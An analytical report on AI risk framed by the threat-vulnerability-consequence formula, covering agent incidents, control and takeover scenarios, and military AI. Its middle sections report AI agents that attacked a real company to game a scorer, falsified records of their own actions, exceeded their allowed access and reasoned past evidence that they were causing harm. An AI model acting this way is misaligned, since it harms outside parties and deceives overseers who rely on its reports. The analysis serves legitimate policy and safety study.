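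### Factors that rise and fall together

Multiplying average threat, vulnerability and consequence gives the right answer only if the three factors are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help an analyst predict the others. Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula doesn't adjust for correlations between the factors. The National Research Council agreed and concluded that the product is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism risk.

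An invented example shows how large the error can be. An analyst thinks a water plant is equally likely to be one of two types. If it is large and old, an attack has a 0.9 chance of success and would cost $10 million if it succeeded. If it is small and modern, the chance is 0.1 and the cost $1 million. The average chance of success is 0.5 and the average cost is $5.5 million, so multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $2.75 million per attack. But the expected loss is $9 million for the first type and $0.1 million for the second, which averages $4.55 million. Multiplying the averages misses about 40 per cent of the risk because the type that is easier to attack is also the type that would cost more to lose.

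The error can also put sites in the wrong order. Suppose an attack on another plant has a 0.5 chance of success and would cost $7 million, and both figures are certain. The expected loss is $3.5 million. The shortcut ranks this plant as the greater risk, although the first plant is. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that the possibility of such reversals is enough to refute the general claim that TVC is a useful guide to spending on defence.

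Analysts can correct this fault if they know how the factors are related. They calculate the loss for each type of plant before averaging. The relationship is much harder to estimate for institutions that rely on AI, but there are reasons to expect one. A company that hands more and more of its work to a single model may become easier to disrupt and also lose more from each disruption.

Threat, vulnerability and consequence can depend on each other even without an intelligent adversary, and this can make a measure look better or worse than it is. Better levees lower vulnerability to floods, but they also encourage people to build on the flood plain, which increases the damage when a levee does fail. The National Research Council lists this effect among the deeper uncertainties of flood analysis. Polio vaccination protected people and also slowed the spread of the virus, so its benefit was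 larger than a calculation with a fixed threat would suggest.

### Attackers who adapt

Human opponents can change their plans in response to a defence. Suppose the power grid has two equally important control centres, and attackers have so far chosen between them at random. The operator then makes one impregnable. If the threat to each centre is held fixed, the formula shows risk falling from $100 million a year to $50 million. But if the attackers attack the other centre instead, the risk is still $100 million and the operator has wasted the money it spent on the defence.

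An analyst who ignores switching will overstate the value of a defence. The National Research Council points out that ignoring deterrence has the opposite effect, because some attackers give up when they see the defences. DHS was aware of the problem and added "threat shifting" to its official lexicon of risk terms (DHS, 2010).

Risk analysis can change what attackers do. In an example from Brown and Cox, defenders rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, which the defenders have probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look unlikely to work. He picks the third, so any ranking he has read will be wrong.

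Another of their examples shows that keeping the analysis secret would not be enough. An attacker is choosing between two port cities. An attack has a 30 per cent chance of success at port A and a 60 per cent chance at port B, and could kill a million people at either. The defender can guard one port heavily, which would cut the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or guard both lightly, which would cut them to 200,000 at either port. The standard analysis predicts an attack on B and recommends guarding B.

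But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether an attack on B would work. Six times out of ten he learns that it would, and attacks B. Otherwise he attacks A. Guarding only B now saves 540,000 lives on average, while guarding both saves 576,000. The best defence has changed, even though the defender's estimates of success have not, because it depends on what the attacker can learn, which TVC has no term for. This omission matters because AI could help attackers research and test their plans. Better research does not always favour them, though. If this attacker could investigate both ports, he would abandon the project 28 per cent of the time because he would find that neither attack would work.

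Defenders of the formula, including Ezell, answered that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot consider facts that only the terrorists know, and that nobody had shown the framework to produce better results than chance. Brown and Cox have the stronger case against using TVC to allocate money, because that use depends on numbers nobody can check. However, their examples are deliberately simple, and although a counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, the examples don't show how often real attackers are so well informed.

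DHS had limited confidence in its threat figures. In some grant programmes it cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10, so that the results would depend less on guesses about terrorists. The National Research Council supposes that the weights worked as exponents. If so, doubling the threat to a city would have raised its score by about 15 per cent under the old weight and 7 per cent under the new one, whereas it would have doubled the score in the plain formula.

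### What is left of the formula

FAS knows these criticisms and cites both Cox and the National Research Council. It calls TVC "a heuristic, and not a literal equation", and *Converging Risks* does not estimate any of the three terms, so it avoids the numerical errors described above. But the warning appears in the second chapter, and the executive summary prints the formula without it, so an official who reads only the summary could easily think that someone had calculated risk by multiplying the three terms. Sixteen years earlier, the National Research Council had urged DHS to replace the product with Risk = f(T,V,C), which means only that risk depends in some way on the three factors. This notation would have suited FAS's purpose better.

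Without numbers, officials cannot use the formula to find the cheapest factor to lower, which was its purpose. They can still use it as a checklist. The National Research Council found the three-part framework appropriate for "decomposing risk and organizing information", and FAS mostly uses it that way. For any proposed measure, an official can ask which factor it would lower, how it would affect the other two, and how someone who wanted to cause harm would respond.

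A licence for large training runs, for instance, is meant to reduce threat by keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands. The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer would reduce vulnerability and consequence. In these terms, their objection about flaws in the few permitted models is that a licence would raise consequence. The official cannot use the checklist to work out how much to spend on either policy.

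The threat, vulnerability and consequence framework also cannot rank a pandemic against a nuclear crisis, because FAS counts deaths, escalation and loss of trust among the consequences, and these have no common unit. The National Research Council concluded that if DHS combined very different risks into a single measure, the result would probably be misleading. Ranking such risks would require a political decision about how many deaths should count as equal to a collapse of trust in government.

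Some dangers also don't fit neatly under the three headings. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, avoids the term "threat modelling" because it implies that someone is making the threat, which isn't true of some AI risks. FAS accepts that the line between threat and vulnerability can blur, as when weak oversight lets an AI system become a threat itself.

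For intelligent opponents, Cox recommends a two-level model instead. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response does the least damage. Suppose that an attack on either of the grid's two control centres would cause an expected loss of $100 million, that every $1 million spent on a centre lowers its loss by $5 million, and that the operator has $10 million to spend. If the operator assumes that each centre is equally likely to be the target, the expected loss is $75 million whether the money goes to one centre or is split evenly. The two-level model favours the even split, which limits the loss to $75 million at either centre. If all the money went to one centre, the attacker would strike the other, where the loss would still be $100 million.

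The extra accuracy requires the analyst to know what the attacker wants and can do. The National Research Council judged in 2010 that full game-theoretic methods were not ready for problems of realistic complexity. *Analysis of Alternatives for Risk Assessment Methodologies and Tools* (Nachtigal, Fruetel and colleagues, 2013), a review for DHS, classes game theory as a tool that supports a risk assessment but cannot produce one by itself. With AI, the defender may not even know who the attackers will be, since new groups may gain abilities that only states had before. The checklist needs much less information, so it is reasonable for a first look at a new danger. Anyone who plans to use it to divide a budget between two targets should at least ask first where the attacker would go next.

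## Threat from people and threat from AI systems themselves

In its chapter on threat, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) uses a second heuristic, Threat = Intent × Capability. If either factor is zero, so is the threat. A vaccine laboratory that could grow a deadly virus poses no threat of attack if nobody there wants to release it, and a cult that wants to kill millions poses little threat if it has no means to do so. FAS gives no numbers for this heuristic, as with TVC.

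The multiplication suggests that a new tool proportionally increases the threat most from actors with little skill. AI makes an intelligence agency that already employs skilled hackers somewhat faster. A gang with the same ill will but almost no skill may gain an ability it never had, so the threat from the gang grows by a larger factor, even if the agency remains far more dangerous.

### What AI changes for states, companies and criminals

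According to FAS, AI mostly multiplies abilities that people already have and does not introduce new forms of violence. States are building it into intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, partly because they fear rivals will get ahead. Criminals can automate fraud and attack more computers at once. Terrorists can use AI for propaganda, recruitment and surveillance. States can also act through criminal groups or contractors that use ordinary commercial tools, which makes it harder to tell who was behind an attack.

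AI affects intent in subtler ways. A program that ranks options for an official influences which ones look urgent or feasible, so she may choose one she would not otherwise have considered. AI also makes it harder for rivals to judge each other's intentions. Outsiders cannot check a government's promise that a person approves every strike the way they can check for a missile silo in satellite photographs. Some governments and firms exaggerate what their systems can do, to deter enemies or attract investors, and others hide it. In a crisis, a rival may therefore act on a mistaken fear of what a system can do.

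The Intent × Capability heuristic fits companies badly. They build most of the strongest AI systems but have no wish to hurt anyone, so the formula gives a threat of zero. Yet in the summer of 2026, AI agents running in companies' own tests broke into the computers of outside organisations, which nobody at those companies had intended. Either such events are accidents, which the formula does not cover, or the intent came from something other than a person.

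### The argument that an AI system can be a threat

People in the autonomous power camp take the threat from AI systems themselves seriously. They argue that a capable system could start using harmful means to pursue an aim its developers did not choose, before anyone noticed. The argument depends on four premises, about training, planning, access and oversight, and does not require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone.

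Developers cannot write down everything they want from a model, so they train it against something they can measure. A model rewarded when people rate its answers highly may learn to please people rather than to be accurate. Engineers can correct only the faults they see, and a model rewarded for passing inspections may learn to pass them while keeping its faults. The usual objection is that engineers always work with imperfect targets and correct the faults they find, and there is some evidence for this. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that extra training in good behaviour had reduced one fault, a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence, though it found no single cause when it looked for the fault's origin in its training data.

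The argument assumes that plans for very different goals share some intermediate steps. A system designed to cure a disease and a system designed to win at chess would both benefit from more computing power, and neither could succeed if someone switched it off. Researchers call such steps convergent instrumental goals. Stephen Omohundro described them in 2008, long before any system could act on them. According to FAS, some models in controlled experiments have since manipulated the conditions of their own evaluation or resisted being shut down.

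Critics reply that the theory describes an ideal planner with one fixed goal, and that the experiments often use artificial settings or tell the model to pursue a goal at any cost. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, make this kind of objection in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers read too much into striking anecdotes. FAS takes from such critics the distinction between showing that a model can behave in a certain way and showing that it is likely to do so in ordinary use.

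Defenders of the experiments can argue that crash tests are artificial too, and that nobody should wait for a real crash to learn what a car does in one. This is a good reason to run the experiments, but they don't measure how often the behavior will occur outside them, just as crash tests don't measure how many cars will crash.

The premise about access is that tools and permissions let a system act. A model that only answers questions can do little by itself, while an agent with passwords, memory and a connection to other computers can do a lot. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever deploys the agent can withhold that access. But access makes an agent worth buying, so firms have a commercial reason to grant it. A firm also needs to know what access it has granted, and the companies in the 2026 incidents did not know.

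Finally, the people in charge may fail to notice. Critics have good reason to doubt this, because many models write out their reasoning before they act and developers can read it, an advantage no employer has over a dishonest employee. However, the written reasoning may leave things out, and a company that runs millions of tasks has to rely on other AI systems to read most of it. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test than they would afterwards.

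According to the FAS memo, several speakers at the organization's forum on AGI warned that systems built to succeed in competitive markets might deceive people or avoid shutdown if that helped them keep operating. They also expected failures to be harder to detect and interrupt because they would appear as sustained patterns of behaviour instead of isolated errors.

### When weak oversight creates the threat

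In an ordinary security problem, the threat exists independently of the vulnerability. A thief wants the money whether or not the bank locks its doors. FAS argues that with AI, poor training or oversight may create the threat itself. If developers reward the wrong thing and fail to notice the result, they have created a system with a harmful aim and given it an opportunity to pursue that aim.

Better oversight, like polio vaccination, can therefore reduce both threat and vulnerability. If oversight halves both the chance that an AI system adopts a harmful aim and the chance that a system with such an aim succeeds, the risk falls to a quarter of what it was. An official who counted only the reduction in vulnerability would expect the risk to fall by half, and might spend too little on oversight.

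FAS compares such a system to an insider, someone who has valid credentials and knows how the organisation works. Walls and passwords do little to stop insiders, so security managers limit what each person can access, keep logs and require a colleague's approval for dangerous actions. The same precautions make sense for AI agents. FAS adds that an AI insider could weaken the organisation further, for example by leaving hidden ways back into its systems.

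The comparison between AI models and employees fails in two respects. A thousand employees have different characters, and most would refuse to join a crime, whereas a thousand copies of one model may all have the same flaw. Developers can also put a model back in the same situation repeatedly to see what it does, as Anthropic did after its own incidents, but an employer can't do this with a suspect.

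### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specific flaw and retrieve secret text, the "flag", as proof. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the exercises were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in. During the test, hundreds of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data.

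Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages through a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells.

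As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to pass the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the exercises. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI had not used such a check, so the agents could have received full marks by handing in the flags.

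At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified parts of it. All the falsifications they found were small trials. When agents gave a reason for tampering, it was to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is only partly reassuring, because a record altered to deceive a scorer would also deceive a person who relied on it.

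Some of this behaviour fits the theory of convergent instrumental goals. Without being told to, the agents collected other people's passwords and sought wider access to the internet because these were useful for their task. But the theory also predicts that each agent will try to preserve itself, which fits poorly with the number of agents that volunteered for experiments that might wreck their own attempt at the exercise, in order to give the others information. One agent, which had taken on the role of coordinator, assigned recruiters to talk agents with little time left into volunteering. These sacrifices make more sense if the theory is applied to the group, but it would then have to explain how separate copies come to act as one. An OpenAI researcher suggested that training in teamwork might explain this, a possibility outside the scope of the investigation.

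These events are strong evidence for the premise that oversight may fail. According to OpenAI, agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May. In early July their traffic caused a breakdown, and OpenAI's staff investigated, paused some tests and replaced the software store, which erased the messages. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day new agents had set up new boards. The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, when that company shut out the remaining agents. Most had already stopped, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

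The investigators acknowledge that their work had limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, which helped choose the questions and could remove confidential material. They could not question the main model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although copies of it had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They also had no remit to investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which is the question most relevant to a future loss of control.

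### The Claude models that entered real systems

Anthropic's incidents involved far fewer agents. An outside firm had built hacking exercises in which Claude models were supposed to attack imaginary companies. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did, because the firm had set up the exercises incorrectly. Anthropic announced three incidents on 30 July after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and in September it added a fourth that its first search had missed. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with one copy of a model working alone for 10 to 34 hours.

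The models erred in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack it, because the company had the same name as the imaginary one. An internal research model decided that it had been given a replica of the whole internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from earlier points. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

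Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model then used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In reruns, Anthropic's researchers gave the model clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It more readily acknowledged that it might do harm but carried on much as before, and it stopped only when they gave it unmistakable proof of this.

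In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that interpretation and admitted it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now blames recklessness and biased reasoning, which let the models interpret evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. It found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise.

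Anthropic's change of mind supports the warning in *Lessons from a Chimp* about taking a model's words as proof of its intentions. Summerfield and colleagues were worried about researchers who infer a sinister plan, but Anthropic had inferred an innocent mistake. Researchers can test either inference by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as Anthropic later did.

Anthropic was judging its own products, so outsiders have reason to be cautious about its finding that nothing was hidden. But it has published the Mythos 5 record and agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Its revised account is also harsher on its models than the original, which suggests it was not simply protecting its reputation.

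Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the outside firm had cut off internet access as planned. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on withholding access. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately put it online for a test. The test required internet access, so withholding it was not an option.

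### Rogue actors or reckless tools

The autonomous power camp fears a rogue actor whose aims outlast its task and that tries to prevent people from stopping it. The evidence from 2026 does not show such an actor. The OpenAI agents were trying to pass a test that people had set, and the Claude models were trying to finish an exercise, though in some cases Claude tried to stop.

"Reckless tool" comes closer to describing Opus 4.7, which carried out an order against the wrong company. It does not describe the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because people would not normally call something a tool if it behaved as these agents did. They wrote in their reasoning that the attack was wrong and outside their task, then joined in, divided up the work and experimented with false records.

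Criminal law has a more useful category, recklessness. A driver who races through a town to catch a train does not want to kill anyone, but he knows the danger and accepts it, so the law holds him culpable if he does. The agents' behaviour resembled his, whatever did or did not go on inside them. The heuristic should therefore count a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of another goal as intent. Officials who look only for malice will rate the threat from such systems at zero and miss how quickly the danger grows as the systems become more capable.

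The incidents also weaken the objection that worrying behaviour appears only when researchers set out to provoke it. Nobody designed these exercises to elicit conspiracies, and the victims were real. Still, the models had been told to hack something, their developers had switched off the usual safeguards, and many of the tasks were impossible. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models about 30 per cent. The simulation was designed to resemble the worst case, so these rates are a poor guide to how the models behave in ordinary tasks.

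### Fast takeoff and gradual disempowerment

*Converging Risks* uses the *International AI Safety Report 2026* definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The attack on Hugging Face met only the first half of this definition. Nobody was directing the agents for several days, but Hugging Face could still shut them out, and OpenAI could deactivate the model. FAS describes two ways people might lose the ability to regain control.

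In a fast takeoff, AI speeds up AI research, as in *AI 2027*, until the systems are too capable for anyone to supervise. The AGI memo calls this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, and one speaker at the forum used it to define AGI, as a system able to "automate the process of automation". Even without an army of robots, a rogue system could steal money and computing power, deceive people and copy itself onto badly protected computers.

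FAS compares the result to a computer worm or a pandemic, since both spread by copying themselves without anyone in charge. The NotPetya worm of 2017 did an estimated $10 billion of damage, and Covid-19 cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, though neither the worm nor the virus had any intelligence. These figures don't indicate how likely a takeoff is, and Owen and Bye's test is evidence against an early one.

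Belief in a fast takeoff could be dangerous even if none occurs. A government that expected a rival to gain a permanent lead might drop its safety rules or sabotage the rival's data centres. Participants at the forum doubted that the United States and China were in such a race. They thought that competition between companies was driving progress, and that China was concentrating on spreading AI through its existing industries, with a target of 90 per cent adoption by 2030. They were also sceptical of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, because the original depended on secrecy and government control, which AI research lacks.

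People could lose influence to AI gradually, without a sudden jump in its abilities or a rogue system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, named this idea and argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and voting may not make up for it. For instance, a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

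Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could struggle to reverse the process once they disliked the results, even if it happened slowly. Each transfer of work to AI may be sensible for the firm or ministry that makes it, and a firm or ministry that refused would fall behind its competitors. By the time the overall result was plain, the people who wanted to reverse it would have less economic and political power to do so. This is plausible, but it assumes that governments would fail to protect people's influence by law while they still could. Democracies have sometimes limited the effects of competition, as they did with child labour.

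The two routes call for different precautions. Against a fast takeoff, governments would need early warning that AI was doing its own research, and a tested way to shut systems down. The Federation of American Scientists' AGI memo suggests rehearsing such emergencies and giving companies a secure channel for reporting incidents without fear of punishment. A shutdown plan would do little against gradual disempowerment, because no single system is at fault and society may by then depend on all of them. Governments would have to choose in advance which decisions to reserve for people, and keep enough people trained to make them.

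## Weak points in institutions that rely on AI, above all the military

Armed forces already have to choose which decisions to reserve for people. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gave military integration its own workshop and memo in 2025, and the vulnerability chapter of *Converging Risks* takes most of its examples from the military. Military decisions must be made quickly, with high stakes, against an enemy who wants to cause mistakes. FAS argues that an organisation's vulnerability comes from the choices of its own designers, operators and managers, even when the threat comes from outside. Defenders can therefore often change vulnerability more directly than threat or consequence.

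The chapter describes vulnerability as a loss of control, visibility and restraint. An organisation loses control when it hands tasks to systems that act faster than anyone can question them and are so closely linked that one sets off the next. It loses visibility when its staff cannot tell why a model gave an answer or how it will behave outside test conditions. It loses restraint when it fields systems it has not properly checked because it fears falling behind. These losses make each other worse, because a service in a hurry does less testing, and a commander who cannot tell when a model is wrong has less reason to slow it down.

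### One recommendation, from data to strike

US forces reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president and in the war with Iran. They accessed it through the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the Washington advocacy group ARI, argues that the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of military work is more urgent than the old worry about fully autonomous weapons.

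Few details of these operations are public, so the following example is invented. A program recommends an air strike on a warehouse that it classes as a weapons store. It has combined commercial satellite images, social media posts, a contractor's list of buildings and reports from an ally. The contractor's list is two years old and shows the enemy army as the owner, but the army has since sold the building to a food company. The analyst sees only the combined result and doesn't know that it relies on an old list, which is a loss of visibility. If the strike goes wrong, investigators may struggle to identify the faulty source, and an enemy who knew this could plant false data.

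The model makes the problem worse because it learned from an earlier war in which trucks that arrived at night usually carried weapons. These trucks carry vegetables and travel at night to avoid the heat. The model scored well because the army tested it on images from the earlier war. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, warns that the US Department of Defense lacks the tools to predict how accurate its algorithms will be and how well they will hold up when conditions change.

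Next, people lose control of the decisions. Before the army had the program, the analyst reviewed 80 possible targets in an eight-hour shift and could spend six minutes on each. The program produces 800, which leaves her 36 seconds for each. She can still reject any of them, but she doesn't have time to work out which ones she should. Her approval also reserves an aircraft and changes the strikes planned for later that night, so anyone who wants to reverse it must undo several other decisions as well.

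The loss of restraint happened earlier, when the army bought the program. FAS warns that officials often measure success by how many AI systems they field and how quickly, which gives them a reason to skip tests that might cause delay. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, promised to eliminate "bureaucratic barriers to deeper integration". Some of those barriers are surely outdated paperwork, but people in a hurry also see safety tests as barriers.

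Even so, the US military still faces considerable obstacles to adopting AI. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks, including cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes and testing requirements. The evidence shows that the department's leaders want to move faster, but not yet that the department has abandoned caution.

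The Pentagon's main policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers weapons that select or attack targets with some independence. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, point out that it does not cover programs that only recommend targets, because officials presume that a person still decides. The White House has told the department in a memorandum to update the directive, according to Rocco in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. An update that dealt only with weapons would still not cover the warehouse program.

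### Rented computers and missing precedents

The program also runs on computers that the army does not own. Governments rent storage and processing from cloud companies because they offer more capacity and newer technology than most ministries could build. FAS lists the drawbacks. Several customers share the same machines, and the barriers between them are imperfect. Data centres and undersea cables are targets, and Iran targeted Amazon's data centres in 2026. An attack on the electricity grid could shut down an intelligence system without a direct attack on the system itself. In a crisis, hospitals, banks and the army might all need the same computing capacity, and their contracts may not specify who gets priority.

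Owning the computers would not remove most of these dangers, since an army's own data centre is also a target and a large company can move work between many sites. The army's ability to carry on if the service failed matters more. An outage is a nuisance for an army that can keep its maps and communications working without the cloud, but a more serious problem for one that has dismissed the people who used to do the work.

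The shortage of past cases is harder to remedy. Engineers trust a bridge design because thousands of similar bridges have stood for decades, but AI has advised leaders in few if any real crises between major powers. Even if a system had advised in 30 such crises without a serious error, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in ten, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 crises without a serious error, and even that record would help only if the next crisis resembled the earlier ones.

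Armies try to fill the gap with simulations and with red teams, people who play the attacker. But a simulated enemy may not adapt as a real one would, and a red team can try only the attacks its members think of. *Converging Risks* discloses in a footnote that one of its authors designs war games and would benefit if armies used simulated data to validate their systems, which makes the report's doubts about simulation more credible. FAS adds that officials without evidence tend to reason by analogy, for instance by comparing AI systems to precision-guided bombs, which do not change their behaviour when an enemy feeds them misleading text.

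### Are accidents inevitable?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot see. In a tightly coupled system, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to stop the process. When a system has both properties, small failures will eventually combine and spread before anyone understands them. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they arise from the system's design, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards can make matters worse because they add parts that can interact.

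High-reliability theory came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, who asked why some organisations that do dangerous work had so few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others. On a carrier, jets land within seconds of one another on a crowded deck, and many of the crew are barely out of school. The researchers attributed the low number of accidents to constant training, overlapping checks, and a culture in which people report their own small mistakes without fear of punishment. In an emergency, the person who knows most takes charge, whatever their rank, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing.

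FAS leans towards Perrow but illustrates its argument with the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. Each layer of defence is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Having several layers helps because if three checks each miss one error in ten, and they fail independently, only one error in 1,000 gets past all of them.

More errors get through if the checks share a weakness. In the warehouse example, the program, the analyst and the military lawyer may all consult the contractor's list. Suppose that one error in twenty comes from the list and gets past all three. Each check still misses one error in ten overall, but now about one in twenty gets past all of them, fifty times as many as before. To notice the difference, an official would have to ask where each reviewer gets the facts, because the number of checks is the same.

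Perrow's theory predicts that the worst AI accidents will come from combinations of events nobody had listed, even when every part has passed its tests. It also gives reason to doubt that adding an AI to monitor other AI systems will always help. A long record of fast, closely linked AI systems running without serious accidents would be evidence against the theory. High-reliability theory predicts that organisations using the same model will have very different accident rates, depending on their staff's training and habits. Repeated serious accidents in organisations that outsiders had already judged well run would be evidence against it.

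That judgement has to come before the accident, because afterwards either theory can explain almost anything. To explain the attack on Hugging Face, a follower of Perrow would point to the software store that the agents turned into a message board, a hidden connection of the kind he described, while a high-reliability researcher would point to the store's earlier breakdown as a missed warning.

AI makes the optimists' remedy harder to apply. A carrier's crew learns its equipment over years, whereas a company may replace a model every few months. Staff also cannot report small mistakes they have no way of noticing. However, engineers can rerun a model's mistakes, as Anthropic did, which nobody could do with a reactor. Both theories support adding slack. A compulsory one-hour delay before any non-urgent strike would loosen the links between steps and give a well-trained team time to use its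 training.

### What a human in the loop can do

Officials often answer such worries by promising to keep a "human in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve an action before the machine takes it. A person "on the loop" only watches and can intervene. Neither phrase specifies how much time the person has, what information she sees or whether her superiors will support her if she refuses. The analyst with 36 seconds for each target still counts as being in the loop. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" rather than a human in the loop, and it leaves open what is appropriate.

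People may also approve automated outputs they should question. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. According to FAS, automation bias is strongest under time pressure because people in a hurry cannot spare the effort to check.

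Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answers. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little were the most inclined to defer to it. The tendency to defer levelled off among those who knew most. Task difficulty and participants' confidence in their own ability also made a difference.

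The results suggest that a short course on AI could do harm by teaching officers enough to trust a system but not enough to question it. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because it compared different people rather than following the same people through training. Its participants were also members of the public, who did not face the pressure of protecting lives or answering a waiting commander. Trained officers might do better, or that pressure might make them do worse.

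Reviewers can also trust an AI program too little. Suppose a program recommends 1,000 strikes, and 50 of the recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer catches 40 of the errors and mistakenly rejects 20 good recommendations. A reviewer who trusts the program too much catches only 10 errors, so 40 bad strikes go ahead instead of 10. A reviewer who distrusts the program and rejects half its recommendations at random lets 25 errors through and rejects 475 good recommendations. FAS calls the aim calibrated trust, which means believing the program when it is likely to be right. Knowing that the program is 95 per cent accurate overall does not help much with this, because the reviewer needs to know which 50 recommendations to doubt.

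Reviewers may also lose the skills they need to review well. An analyst who stops studying satellite images herself will get worse at it, so she will have less basis for overruling the program and will depend on it more. FAS presents this as a concern rather than a finding. Armies could guard against it by having analysts regularly work without the program, though that would take some of the time the program was meant to save.

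### The case for military AI

Unaided people make terrible mistakes in war. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computers recorded the airliner climbing, but sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards them. A program that pointed out the contradiction might have prevented the disaster.

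The Atlantic Council's *Eye to Eye in AI* argues that AI could lift some of the "fog of war" by combining scattered information, and that self-driving supply trucks would keep soldiers off dangerous roads. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, believes the department has used too little AI in the past. If he is right, delay also leads to deaths, though nobody will investigate whether a better system would have prevented them.

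Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that making fewer mistakes than people is not enough to justify adopting an AI system, since AI fails in different and less predictable ways. They want society to decide how much risk it will accept, as it did with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear plants of one death a year for every 10,000 people. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using talk of a race with China to set looser limits themselves.

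A commander who must choose immediately between a program and a tired analyst needs to compare the two, since a fixed limit that both would fail does not help with that choice. But average error rates can hide a serious danger. Suppose 100 bases face the same problem, and each has an analyst with a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong. A model used at every base has only a 4 per cent chance, so it makes fewer errors on average, but one time in 25 all 100 bases are wrong together. With analysts who judge independently, that would practically never happen. An army therefore has good reason to keep some targeting analysts who work from different data, even if they are individually less accurate than the model.

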